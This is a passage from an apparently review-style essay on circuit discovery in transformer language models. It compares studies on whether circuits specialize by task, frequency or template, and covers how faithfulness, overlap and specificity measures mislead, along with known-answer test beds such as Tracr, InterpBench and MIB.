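The transfer tests gave little support to this idea. Makou and colleagues took the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges specific to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by an average of 0.733 on the other conditions, or 97 percent as much. So edges that looked specific to rare words helped almost as much with common words. In all but the smallest model, the edges that occurred in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of a full circuit's performance.

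They also copied the residual stream at the last word from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the answer followed the copied activations at least 94 percent of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band. They call the whole pattern *phantom specialization*.

In the largest model, however, circuits for rarer words reached 92.1 percent accuracy on more common words, while circuits for more common words reached only 71.7 percent on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the bigger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. When they repeated the study on a grammar task, where the circuits for rare words were not systematically bigger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Size is a plausible explanation, but with a 20-point gap, "interchangeable" is a little too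 strong.

### A task with two known routes

A method that never detects specialization would also have indicated that the frequency bands share a mechanism, so Makou and colleagues built a case where they knew two mechanisms existed. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cues. After the first cue, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a word in a list and copy what followed it. After the second, it must ignore the list and answer from a table it memorized in training. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can have different correct answers.

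Seven of the ten models learned both rules. The researchers first removed whole groups of components. In six models, removing the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not the memorized answers, and removing the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse. They then looked for circuits only in these six.

Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Each circuit transferred almost perfectly to other prompts for the same rule. On the other rule's prompts, it was right 58 percent of the time, and guessing between the two rules' answers would be right 50 percent of the time. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not improve performance on the other. The procedure can therefore find real specialization when it is this clear-cut, but the control does not show that it would find two mechanisms that compete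 or mix in a large pretrained model.

### What happens to the unselected edges

Makou and colleagues argue that a common way of evaluating circuits hides all of this. Suppose a head sends its output to ten later components, and the circuit includes only one of those edges. An *edge-level* evaluation keeps that edge and ablates the other nine, while a *source-level* evaluation keeps all ten because the head belongs to the circuit.

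They compared the two evaluation methods on the edges common to all conditions. Source-level evaluation raised the accuracy of these edges by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, so it could make an incomplete set of edges look nearly complete.

Whether this counts as inflation depends on what the researcher claims. A researcher who proposes a circuit of heads, as Wang and colleagues did for IOI, doesn't specify which of a head's outputs matter, so it is reasonable to keep them all. But if a researcher reports 400 edges and then keeps thousands of others during the test, the score doesn't apply to those 400.

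### Why both results can hold

Rai et al. and Makou et al. changed different things about their prompts. Adding a third person to an IOI sentence, or asking about the eighth object instead of the first, can change what the model has to compute, but using a rarer word in a copying task doesn't, because the rule is still to copy whatever came next. It would be surprising if models needed a second mechanism to copy rare words, but less so if they tracked the first and last objects in a list differently.

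Both studies also suggest that overlap is weak evidence about whether two circuits share a mechanism. In the 136 pairs, the median Jaccard index was 0.54 when both circuits transferred, 0.55 when only one did, and 0.45 when neither did. The first two medians are nearly equal, so overlap would not have distinguished those cases. Even 0.45 is higher than the 0.37 that Makou and colleagues found for circuits that mostly transferred. The studies used different models and methods, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they don't support a rule such as "below 0.5, the mechanisms differ". Transfer tests address the question much more directly, because they measure whether one circuit can perform the other's task.

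Transfer results aren't decisive either. When transfer fails in only one direction, one circuit may be missing a few edges that harder prompts require. Rai and colleagues kept the same share of edges in every circuit, which rules out a simple difference in size, but a harder variant could still need edges that an easier one doesn't. Successful transfer can also mislead, since the circuit from the mixture of addition and entity binding worked on both tasks but contained two mechanisms.

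### Degeneracy in the network or in the method

Makou and colleagues compare their finding to degeneracy in animals, where different circuits can produce the same behavior. But they distinguish three reasons a researcher might find several circuits for one task. The discovery method may be unstable and return different edges each time. Several small subgraphs may reproduce the behavior equally well, so there is no unique answer. Or the model may contain several independent pathways, which is closest to what biologists mean by degeneracy.

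Their data show the first two. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of edges recurred in all three runs on the same band, yet the circuits performed equally well. The third remains open, and one of their results counts against its simplest version. When they ablated a circuit's edges and left the rest of the network intact, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits. If there had been a second complete pathway elsewhere, it should have kept working. A common core with some replaceable connections around it would fit the data better than two parallel circuits. Degeneracy of this kind differs from self-repair, where later components change their output after an ablation.

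Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, prove that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. Their argument relies on the edges' contributions to the answer roughly adding up. Suppose five edges contribute 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the logit difference, and the model gives the right answer whenever the total is at least 7. The edges worth 5 and 2 are enough, and so are the edges worth 4 and 3, though the two pairs share no edges. With thousands of edges, there are an enormous number of subsets, and many will have nearly the same total.

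The proof assumes that the network is approximately linear near the inputs in question, and it shows only that such circuits exist. It doesn't imply that the model has several mechanisms. In the example, the intact network adds up all five contributions to get 15. The two pairs are different parts of that one computation, and a researcher who found either pair could call it the circuit. Méloux and colleagues have found many valid circuits for one behavior in toy networks, where they could check every candidate.

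### The effect of tied scores

Overlap can depend on details that seem too minor to report. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Some models were ordinary, or *dense*, while others were trained with a fixed share of their weights held at zero.

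Sheng and Fu listed the ten most important attention heads in a dense model and in one with 75 percent of its weights set to zero. The two lists had a Jaccard index of 0.666, which corresponds to about eight heads in common. But many heads had exactly the same score, and the program broke ties by choosing the lowest-numbered heads, so both lists tended to include the same ones. When they broke ties at random, using the same models and scores, the index fell to 0.028, or about half a head in common on average.

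High overlap can also be little more than chance would produce. Repeated extractions from one model had an overlap index of about 0.8 for groups of connections, but at 75 percent sparsity, random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77. Sheng and Fu want circuit papers to state which graph they report, how they selected it, how they handled ties, and what overlap random selection would produce.

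### Circuits for each template

Many datasets for circuit discovery come from *templates*, sentence frames that a program fills in with words. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) studies what happens when the frame changes. One of its tasks is subject–verb agreement, where "The book on the table" takes "is" and "The books on the table" takes "are".

Researchers found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits also depended on the template for IOI and a third task, and in Pythia-160M. This agrees with the earlier finding that the order of the names changes GPT-2's circuit for IOI.

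Wu and colleagues conclude that if new templates activate new circuits, nobody can find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase it in countless ways, or know how an intervention will work on an unfamiliar phrasing. In one case, they used a circuit that favored plural verbs on one prompt to patch another prompt, and the model shifted toward singular verbs instead.

That case is worrying, but the rest of the evidence compares edges, and low overlap is weak evidence of different mechanisms. An overlap close to zero is much more extreme than anything Makou and colleagues saw, though, and transfer tests between the two groups would help show whether their mechanisms differ. The agreement templates fell into only two groups, and if that number stopped growing as researchers added phrasings, a short list of circuits could cover the task, however many templates it has.

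It isn't clear that using networks with few nonzero weights solves the problem, although such networks have smaller circuits and perhaps less room for duplicates. Wu and colleagues tested sparse models built for computer code. As the models became sparser, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks, by a comparable amount. The models may simply have been reusing the same few parts for everything.

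Wu and colleagues also suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This would replace a human category with one based on the model, but every task would then have exactly one circuit by definition. Researchers would still have to find out which prompts engage the same circuit, and how those groups relate to the tasks people care about.

### Circuits that survive small changes to the data

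Some of the instability is avoidable. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) propose a way to find components whose selection doesn't depend on a few examples. They delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability, run any discovery method on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. The circuit includes only the components that almost every run selects. It leaves out those that almost every run rejects, as well as those with mixed results, on which the method *abstains*.

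This comes with a mathematical guarantee. If p is the probability of deleting an example and τ is the share of runs that must agree, the decisions about all components on which the method doesn't abstain stay the same under any r changes to the dataset, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down.

A change means adding, removing or replacing one example. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the ratio is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. To cover five changes at the same level of agreement, p must be about 0.89. A typical run then keeps only 11 examples out of 100, so protection against more changes requires a larger dataset. With enough data, Anani and colleagues obtained a guarantee that covers 59 changes.

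The circuits also became smaller. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit needed 12.9 percent of the edges to reach full accuracy, compared with 30 percent for the ordinary method. On a shifted set of IOI prompts, it needed 48.7 percent instead of 80. In an image network, certification removed neurons that responded to hands and wrists from the circuit for digital watches. These neurons presumably got into the ordinary circuit because photographs of watches often include an arm.

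The guarantee covers the procedure's output and doesn't imply that the model has one mechanism. If half of the prompts are additions and half are about boxes, random deletion will usually leave a roughly even mix, so most runs should select both mechanisms and the procedure could certify the mixture. Replacing a handful of prompts is also a much smaller change than switching templates.

Degeneracy creates a different problem. If two edges can replace each other and each appears in half of the runs, the method will abstain on both, and the circuit may lose a step it needs. Makou and colleagues saw something similar when they kept only the edges common to all five conditions. In the largest model, these edges retained just 14 percent of the full circuit's accuracy, while edges common to at least three conditions retained nearly all of it. Anani and colleagues report high accuracy for their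 circuits, so the problem was evidently not severe in the cases they tested.

### Removing another task's circuit

Even a stable circuit that covers every prompt could consist of parts the model uses for everything. *Specificity* is the degree to which removing a task's circuit harms that task more than other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured specificity for six tasks, including IOI, addition and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

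They scored the components on 1,000 prompts per task and defined the task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10 percent on at least half of the prompts. Then they set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on all six tasks. The *specificity gap* is the drop in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is set to zero, minus the average drop when one of the other five is. If accuracy on IOI falls by 50 points without the IOI circuit and by an average of 48 without one of the others, the gap is 2 points.

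They did this with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which both estimate the effect of patching for all components at once. They also repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons instead of whole heads and MLP blocks. In the table, *reuse* is the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.

| Units | Scoring method | Specificity gap (points) | Median reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
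| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 78.4% |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 3.9% |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 4.5% |

When circuits were made of attention heads and MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own. On most tasks, the circuits still passed the usual test of necessity, because removing them did more harm than removing random components of the same number and type. A researcher who studied only addition would have good evidence that the addition circuit matters for addition, but no sign that it matters about as much for science questions.

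Neuron circuits, by contrast, were fairly specific, but a task's circuit contained only a small part of what the model used on any one prompt. In a model with 250,000 MLP neurons, a prompt's circuit has 25,000 of them, and only 3.9 percent of those, fewer than 1,000, would belong to the task's circuit. IOI was an exception, in that removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. This may be because the important parts for this task are attention heads, which a circuit of MLP neurons leaves out.

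The low reuse has at least two possible explanations. The model may process the prompts of a task in different ways, as Rai and colleagues found for some variants, or it may use different neurons for the same purpose. Transfer tests between groups of prompts could help distinguish these explanations. When Li and Subramani tried learned features, a unit of intermediate size, in one model, the results were close to those for neurons.

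MLP blocks account for much of the lack of specificity. In Llama-3.2-3B they make up about 4 percent of the components but up to 41 percent of a circuit, and in the two Gemma models EAP-IG selected almost nothing else. Seventeen components of Llama-3.2-3B belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. Zero-ablating a whole block can disrupt later layers on any task, so we should expect some general damage. However, the conclusions held when Li and Subramani used mean ablation, so zeroing alone doesn't explain them.

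In one comparison, changing the scoring method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, while the circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) builds a similar check into circuit discovery. It scores a circuit by how much removing it harms the target task compared with the model's other tasks. A component that every task depends on would therefore add little to the score, even if removing it greatly harmed the target task.

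### Reused parts

Shared components may also make models easier to study. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick reported in 2024 that GPT-2 Medium uses largely the same circuit for IOI and for Colored Objects, a task about the colors of listed items. According to Li and Subramani, the two circuits shared 78 percent of their attention heads. Merullo and colleagues took the overlap as evidence of a shared algorithm. If they are right, a model has a limited stock of operations, such as "find the duplicate" or "copy this item", and researchers could study each one once and recognize it elsewhere.

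Li and Subramani object that the model might need the shared heads for every task. The circuits they found overlapped even between addition and science questions, where a common algorithm seems unlikely. But most of that overlap came from MLP blocks, and Merullo and colleagues counted attention heads, so the new results don't refute the earlier one. An unrelated third task would be a better test. If removing the shared heads lowered performance on IOI and Colored Objects but not on addition, general usefulness would not explain the overlap.

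The same head can also have different functions in different tasks. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) points out that the task may change which facts a shared head responds to and how its output affects later components. Krakauer's motor neuron, which fires for a finger movement and for a whole-arm movement, presents the same difficulty.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model's answers show signs of a language impairment such as aphasia, as judged by a classifier. It used two tasks, one about Cinderella and one about a sandwich. In most of the models, the two sets of heads for a given impairment overlapped more than chance would predict. But removing only the shared heads never produced the impairment on either task, and just one of 18 lesions worked on both tasks. The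 overlap therefore explained very little, and in this case the shared heads were not the core of a general language circuit.

### Double dissociation in networks

A patient with brain damage who can no longer do task A but can still do task B may have lost something particular to A, or A may be harder and suffer first from any damage. Neuropsychologists use a double dissociation, in which another patient can do A but not B, to rule out the second explanation.

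The specificity gap contains the same logic. Suppose the drop in accuracy depended only on how fragile the task is and how harmful the removal is, and the two added up. Call the fragility of two tasks f(A) and f(B), and the harm from removing their circuits h(A) and h(B). The gap for task A would be

[f(A) + h(A)] − [f(A) + h(B)] = h(A) − h(B),

and the gap for task B would be h(B) − h(A). The two sum to zero. A positive average over the tasks therefore requires a particular match between circuits and tasks, and a double dissociation means that both gaps are positive. By this standard, the neuron circuits of Li and Subramani show specialization on average, and their component circuits under EAP-IG show hardly any.

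*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) provides the clearest parallel to the classic cases. It reports ablations for all 2,070 ordered pairs of 46 tasks in six models. Removing the neurons selected for one language task lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4 percent and on tasks from other domains by less than 0.5 percent. The models then made errors in syntax and word forms but largely kept their ability to reason. Without the neurons selected for physical reasoning, they wrote well-formed sentences but reached the wrong conclusions.

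Some experiments show that one task can be harmed while another is spared, but don't show the reverse. Sheng and Fu removed the components that a model used for combined proofs but not for the simple proofs that make them up. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from nearly 100 percent to between 29.5 and 94 percent, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simple proofs remained almost perfect. These components might be specific to combining steps, but combined proofs are also harder, so a neuropsychologist would ask for a second lesion that harms the simple proofs and spares the combined ones. That may be impossible here, because a model that can't do the simple steps probably can't combine them.

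Critics such as Young and colleagues reject inferring a brain region's function from the pattern of deficits that follows damage to it, and their objection applies to language models too. If removing certain neurons impairs a model's physical reasoning, those neurons might carry out the reasoning, or they might only supply information about the objects in the question.

A pattern of deficits is more useful when researchers have specific alternatives to test. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tests whether a model stores a fact once and retrieves it for every task. If it does, damaging the store should harm that fact on all tasks, and damaging one task's retrieval mechanism should harm all facts on that task. Instead, ablating the components for one fact on one task lowered performance on that combination by 10 to 93 percent, while performance on the same fact in other tasks, and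 on other facts in the same task, changed by at most 2 percent. This counts against a single shared store, at least for the facts and tasks in the study. It also means that a circuit for "factual recall" could be too broad a description even when the task and the templates stay the same.

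## Testing the methods where the answer is known

When two discovery methods find different circuits for the same task in a trained language model, researchers have no known answer to check them against. Jonas and Kording wanted researchers to test their methods first on systems they already understand. This is easier for network researchers than for neuroscientists, because they can build a transformer that implements a circuit they chose and check whether a method finds it.

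### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, without training. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP block does, and others select certain positions and average their values, as an attention head does.

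Their main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the characters so far are "x". It first marks every "x" with 1 and everything else with 0, then averages the marks up to the current position:

| Input | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr represents the program as a graph of operations, works out which values each operation can produce, and translates each operation into an MLP block or an attention head. It then assigns these pieces to layers, gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, and writes out the weights. In this model, an MLP block makes the marks and an attention head averages them. Tracr builds models from pairs of attention and MLP layers, so this model also has an attention layer and an MLP block that do nothing. If a method includes either in the circuit, its result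 is definitely wrong.

### What ACDC recovers

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on this model. They split each attention head into several parts, and at that level of detail the true circuit has 10 edges. When ACDC replaced the activations on removed edges with zeros, it recovered the circuit perfectly.

ACDC did much worse with activations from other inputs. Conmy and colleagues scored it by the *AUC*, which is roughly the chance that a method ranks a random true edge above a random false one, so guessing gives about 0.5. ACDC scored 0.679 on this model and 0.200 on a second compiled model, which reverses lists.

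ACDC also missed every part of the circuit that depended only on position, until the researchers randomized the position information in the corrupted inputs. Without that change, the position information is the same in both runs, so patching can't detect its effect. A researcher who got the same result in GPT-2 small might have concluded that position doesn't matter.

The perfect score with zeros doesn't carry over to trained models. On a task about completing Python documentation, ACDC with zeros kept 177 edges instead of 98 and still matched the trained model's output less well. Zeros probably work in compiled models because most activations there are already zero. A researcher who had used Tracr to choose an ablation would have picked the wrong one for this task.

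Conmy and colleagues also confirmed, in a tiny transformer, that ACDC keeps only one of two heads that can each produce the answer. A gradient-based method found neither head.

### Training a known circuit into a network

Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. A compressed sorting model remained almost perfectly accurate, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs as the original's. It apparently encoded where each number should go differently, so the original program no longer described the model exactly.

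In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead train a new transformer and make the known circuit part of the training objective. They assign each component of the compiled model to a component of the new one. The new model has to give the right output and respond correctly to activation patching. Patching an assigned component must change the output as it does in the compiled model, while patching an unassigned component must leave the output unchanged.

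Suppose the input is "xacx" and the researchers insert the marks from "ccxa", which are 0, 0, 1, 0. The compiled model now outputs 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, so the new model must give the same output when its marking component receives the activation from "ccxa". Replacing an unassigned component's activation must leave the original output, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, unchanged. When Gupta and colleagues dropped this last requirement, unassigned components often affected the output.

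InterpBench has 86 such models, 85 from programs and one from a simplified version of the IOI circuit. In the example InterpBench examined, the weights were distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained transformer. But the circuits are known only for some interventions. Only components in the circuit mattered under mean or resampling ablation, but others also mattered under zero ablation. Training allows a component outside the circuit to contribute a constant, so it can play the same permissive role as Nif in the zebra finch's song.

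Gupta and colleagues tested several discovery methods on 16 of the models. ACDC clearly outperformed *subnetwork probing*, which uses training to learn which parts to keep. Earlier comparisons, mostly on circuits found by hand, had shown no clear difference between the two. EAP, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, did poorly, while EAP-IG, a more careful version, did about as well as ACDC. The researchers suspect that EAP did poorly because these models have unusually small gradients, perhaps from being trained to perfect scores. If so, part of the ranking is due to an unusual property of the test models.

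When the true circuit is known, we can also measure which kinds of mistakes a method makes. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 72 to 81 percent of the errors three methods made on 16 InterpBench models were missed edges. EAP-IG missed an average of 1.65 true edges per model and added 0.54 false ones. The main risk on these models is therefore an incomplete circuit, whereas lesioning the 6502 chip produced false candidates.

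Test beds of this kind are hard to extend. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) started with 30 more programs but kept only eight, because 21 of the trained transformers failed to reproduce their program and one program took too long to compile. So far, the known answers are mostly about where a circuit is. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds a description of what each component does, so researchers can check explanations as well as locations.

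### One known answer in MIB

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, compares discovery methods on IOI, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question in four language models. It also includes one small model that they trained, as in InterpBench, to contain a known IOI circuit. The correct circuit is known only for this model. For the others, MIB scores a method by the average gap between its circuits' faithfulness and 1 across a range of circuit sizes.

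| Method | Known circuit: AUC (higher is better) | IOI in GPT-2 small: faithfulness gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each edge separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP with activations from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG (activations version) | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Patching each edge separately gave the best faithfulness on GPT-2 small but did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that the effects of single edges may not predict what happens when many are ablated together. EAP with average activations came second on the known circuit but had a much larger faithfulness gap than the other versions, partly because the faithfulness test uses activations from another prompt. One small model isn't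 enough to decide which ranking to trust, but a good faithfulness score evidently doesn't guarantee that a method finds the right edges.

Another part of MIB tests whether methods can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. Researchers take the activity thought to hold the carry and replace it with the corresponding activity from 30 + 47, which has no carry. The model should then answer 32 instead of 42. In Llama-3.1 8B, the best method produced the expected answer 65 percent of the time in its best layer. Nobody knows whether Llama carries the 1, so the method may have missed the variable in the other cases, or the model may not use it.

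*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight new circuit methods from three teams. Some combine the scores of several older methods, and another discards edges whose effect changes sign between samples. Several reached a faithfulness gap of 0.02 on GPT-2 small, but the published results again include no score for any of them on the known circuit.

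### When faithfulness favors the worse circuit

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how circuits are scored. They took circuits from ten InterpBench models and four tasks in pretrained models, and made alternatives of the same size by swapping components. For each pair of circuits, they compared the faithfulness scores with how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts.

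When ablation used activations from other prompts, the worse circuit got the better faithfulness score in 0.7 to 16.3 percent of pairs of alternatives, depending on the task. This could happen far more often with zero ablation, as in one InterpBench model, where the worse circuit got the better score in 72 percent of comparisons between the known circuit and an alternative. The circuit with the better score agreed with the full model 61 percentage points less often than the other, on average.

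Geng and colleagues argue that ablating everything outside a circuit changes the conditions it works in, so a circuit can score well partly because it tolerates the change. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the wrong preference reversed in 96. But their measure of which circuit is better also involves ablating everything else, so some of the disagreement is between two imperfect scores, particularly where the difference in answers was small.

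### Many explanations of one tiny network

These tests assume there is one right circuit to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

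They first looked for circuits that compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and kept every interpretation that was consistent with the neuron's activations. This left about 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

A made-up neuron shows how this can happen. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are. If a researcher counts activations above 0.25 as "on", the neuron computes OR, but with a cutoff of 0.75 it computes AND, and both readings fit the activations perfectly.

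Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "OR but not AND", for example, or as "the first input without the second, or the second without the first". They tested two candidate algorithms by swapping activations between inputs, and found that both could be mapped onto the network in ways that passed every test, with 159 such mappings in total.

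Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation when they started with circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

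These results count against the expectation that complete access will settle which explanation is right. The researchers had every weight and activation, without noise, and searched exhaustively, yet thousands of incompatible explanations met the accepted criteria. Unlike the 6502, a trained network has no designers' plans that researchers could use to choose among them.

One reply is to add criteria. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would be enough, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an explanation. They are more hopeful about requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify whatever it leaves out. This would rule out both AND and OR as complete descriptions of the made-up neuron, which counts how many of its inputs are 1. Some of the thousands of explanations may likewise be rough versions of a better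 one. A task with more varied inputs might also exclude more candidates, since XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from noise.

The other, pragmatic reply is that an explanation only has to be good enough for some purpose. All 85 circuits are equally good for predicting the answer to XOR, but many of them may give the wrong answer to someone who wants to know what happens when a particular neuron fails. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently and make the same predictions. Researchers who take the pragmatic view have to state an explanation's purpose before they can say whether a method has succeeded.

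### Stroke patients as an outside reference

In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) propose an outside reference for interpreting large language models. Neurologists have long recorded which language errors follow damage to which parts of the brain, and the researchers ask whether a damaged language model makes errors that fit the same pattern.

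They used data from two tests, picture naming (214 stroke patients) and sentence completion (184 stroke patients). They sorted the errors into types, such as semantic errors (calling a sheep a "goat") and phonemic errors (calling it a "sheeb"). For each of 24 brain regions, they then fitted a regression to predict the amount of damage from a patient's mix of errors. The regressions explained at most 26 percent of the variation in damage to any region.

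Next they damaged a model with 13 billion parameters that can process both images and text. They damaged one of its 40 layers at a time by multiplying some of the layer's weights by 1 + ε, where ε is random noise. For example, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.30 if ε is −0.4. They gave the damaged model the same tests and entered its errors into the regressions, which predicted a brain lesion. They compared this prediction with the average lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's, and with the lesions of random groups of five patients.

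The patients with similar errors were the better match in 67.1 percent of 1,987 versions of the damage for picture naming, and in 68.3 percent of 2,228 versions for sentence completion. Chance would give about 50 percent. The median increase in correlation was small, at 0.07 to 0.08. The reported p-values are tiny, but many versions differ only slightly in the amount of noise, so the versions are not thousands of independent tests.

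A more serious problem is that the design makes some agreement likely whatever the language model does. The regressions were fit to these same patients' errors and lesions. Given an invented mix of errors, they would still predict a lesion, and patients with similar errors would tend to have similar lesions. Comparing the result with random patients doesn't rule this out, so invented error profiles would be a better control. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem for the finding that semantic and phonemic errors pointed to different pathways in the brain, since the patients' data already contain that division.

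Even a much closer match would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because any system that stores similar words close together should make semantic errors when someone adds noise. A patient might say "goat" because damage has blurred the difference between the two animals, or because the right word is hard to retrieve. A language model might make the same error because noise has moved an activation toward the vector for a similar word. Fridriksson and colleagues don't claim that the mechanisms are the same, and they found clear differences. The model made far fewer phonemic errors, probably because it works with tokens rather than sounds.

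They suggest reversing the test by finding which damage to the model best reproduces each patient's errors. If patients with semantic problems consistently matched damage to the middle layers, and patients with phonological problems matched damage elsewhere, the model's layers would at least divide up language somewhat as the brain does. This would still be a pattern of deficits, with the difficulties that Young and colleagues found in such patterns. It would also concern whole layers, so it couldn't tell a researcher whether a proposed circuit of 26 heads is correct. (Two of the authors have stakes in companies that hold patents on the method.)

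### From small networks to large ones

Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a "worst-case analysis" because they presume that a method that fails on such simple models will not work on large ones. This is reasonable, but EAP may have failed because these models have small gradients, which larger models may not have. Researchers should therefore find out why a method failed before rejecting it. Some failures would occur in any transformer, such as missing position because both inputs have the same positions.

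Success on these models is harder to generalize because each InterpBench model has one circuit for one task, while a large language model uses the same components for many tasks. Training also discourages components outside the known circuit from affecting the answer, so these models should have few of the backups that complicate ablation in GPT-2 small. Researchers know the correct circuit partly because of these simplifications, which also make it easier to find. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat tests on compiled models as a minimum bar.

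Another limit is that someone has to know an algorithm before building it into a network. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had AI agents write a transformer's weights directly, without training. On 13 algorithmic tasks, including sorting and multiplication, the networks written by Claude Opus 5.5 got every hidden test example right, mostly by implementing well-known algorithms. The networks for ordinary language tasks were much cruder. One classified the sentiment of sentences using 1,515 handwritten word patterns and a simple rule for negation, and those for recognizing paraphrases did worse than always giving the most common answer. If Lillicrap and Kording are right that trained networks may have no compact description, better programmers won't fully close this gap.

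Researchers can still make test beds more demanding. Makou and colleagues' small transformers with two known routes are a step in that direction, and Gupta and colleagues suggest building many circuits into each model. Researchers could also add a backup, a component that supplies only a constant, or a head that two tasks share, and check whether a method identifies each one correctly. They would then know which of these situations the method can handle, but would still have to find out which ones occur in a given large model.
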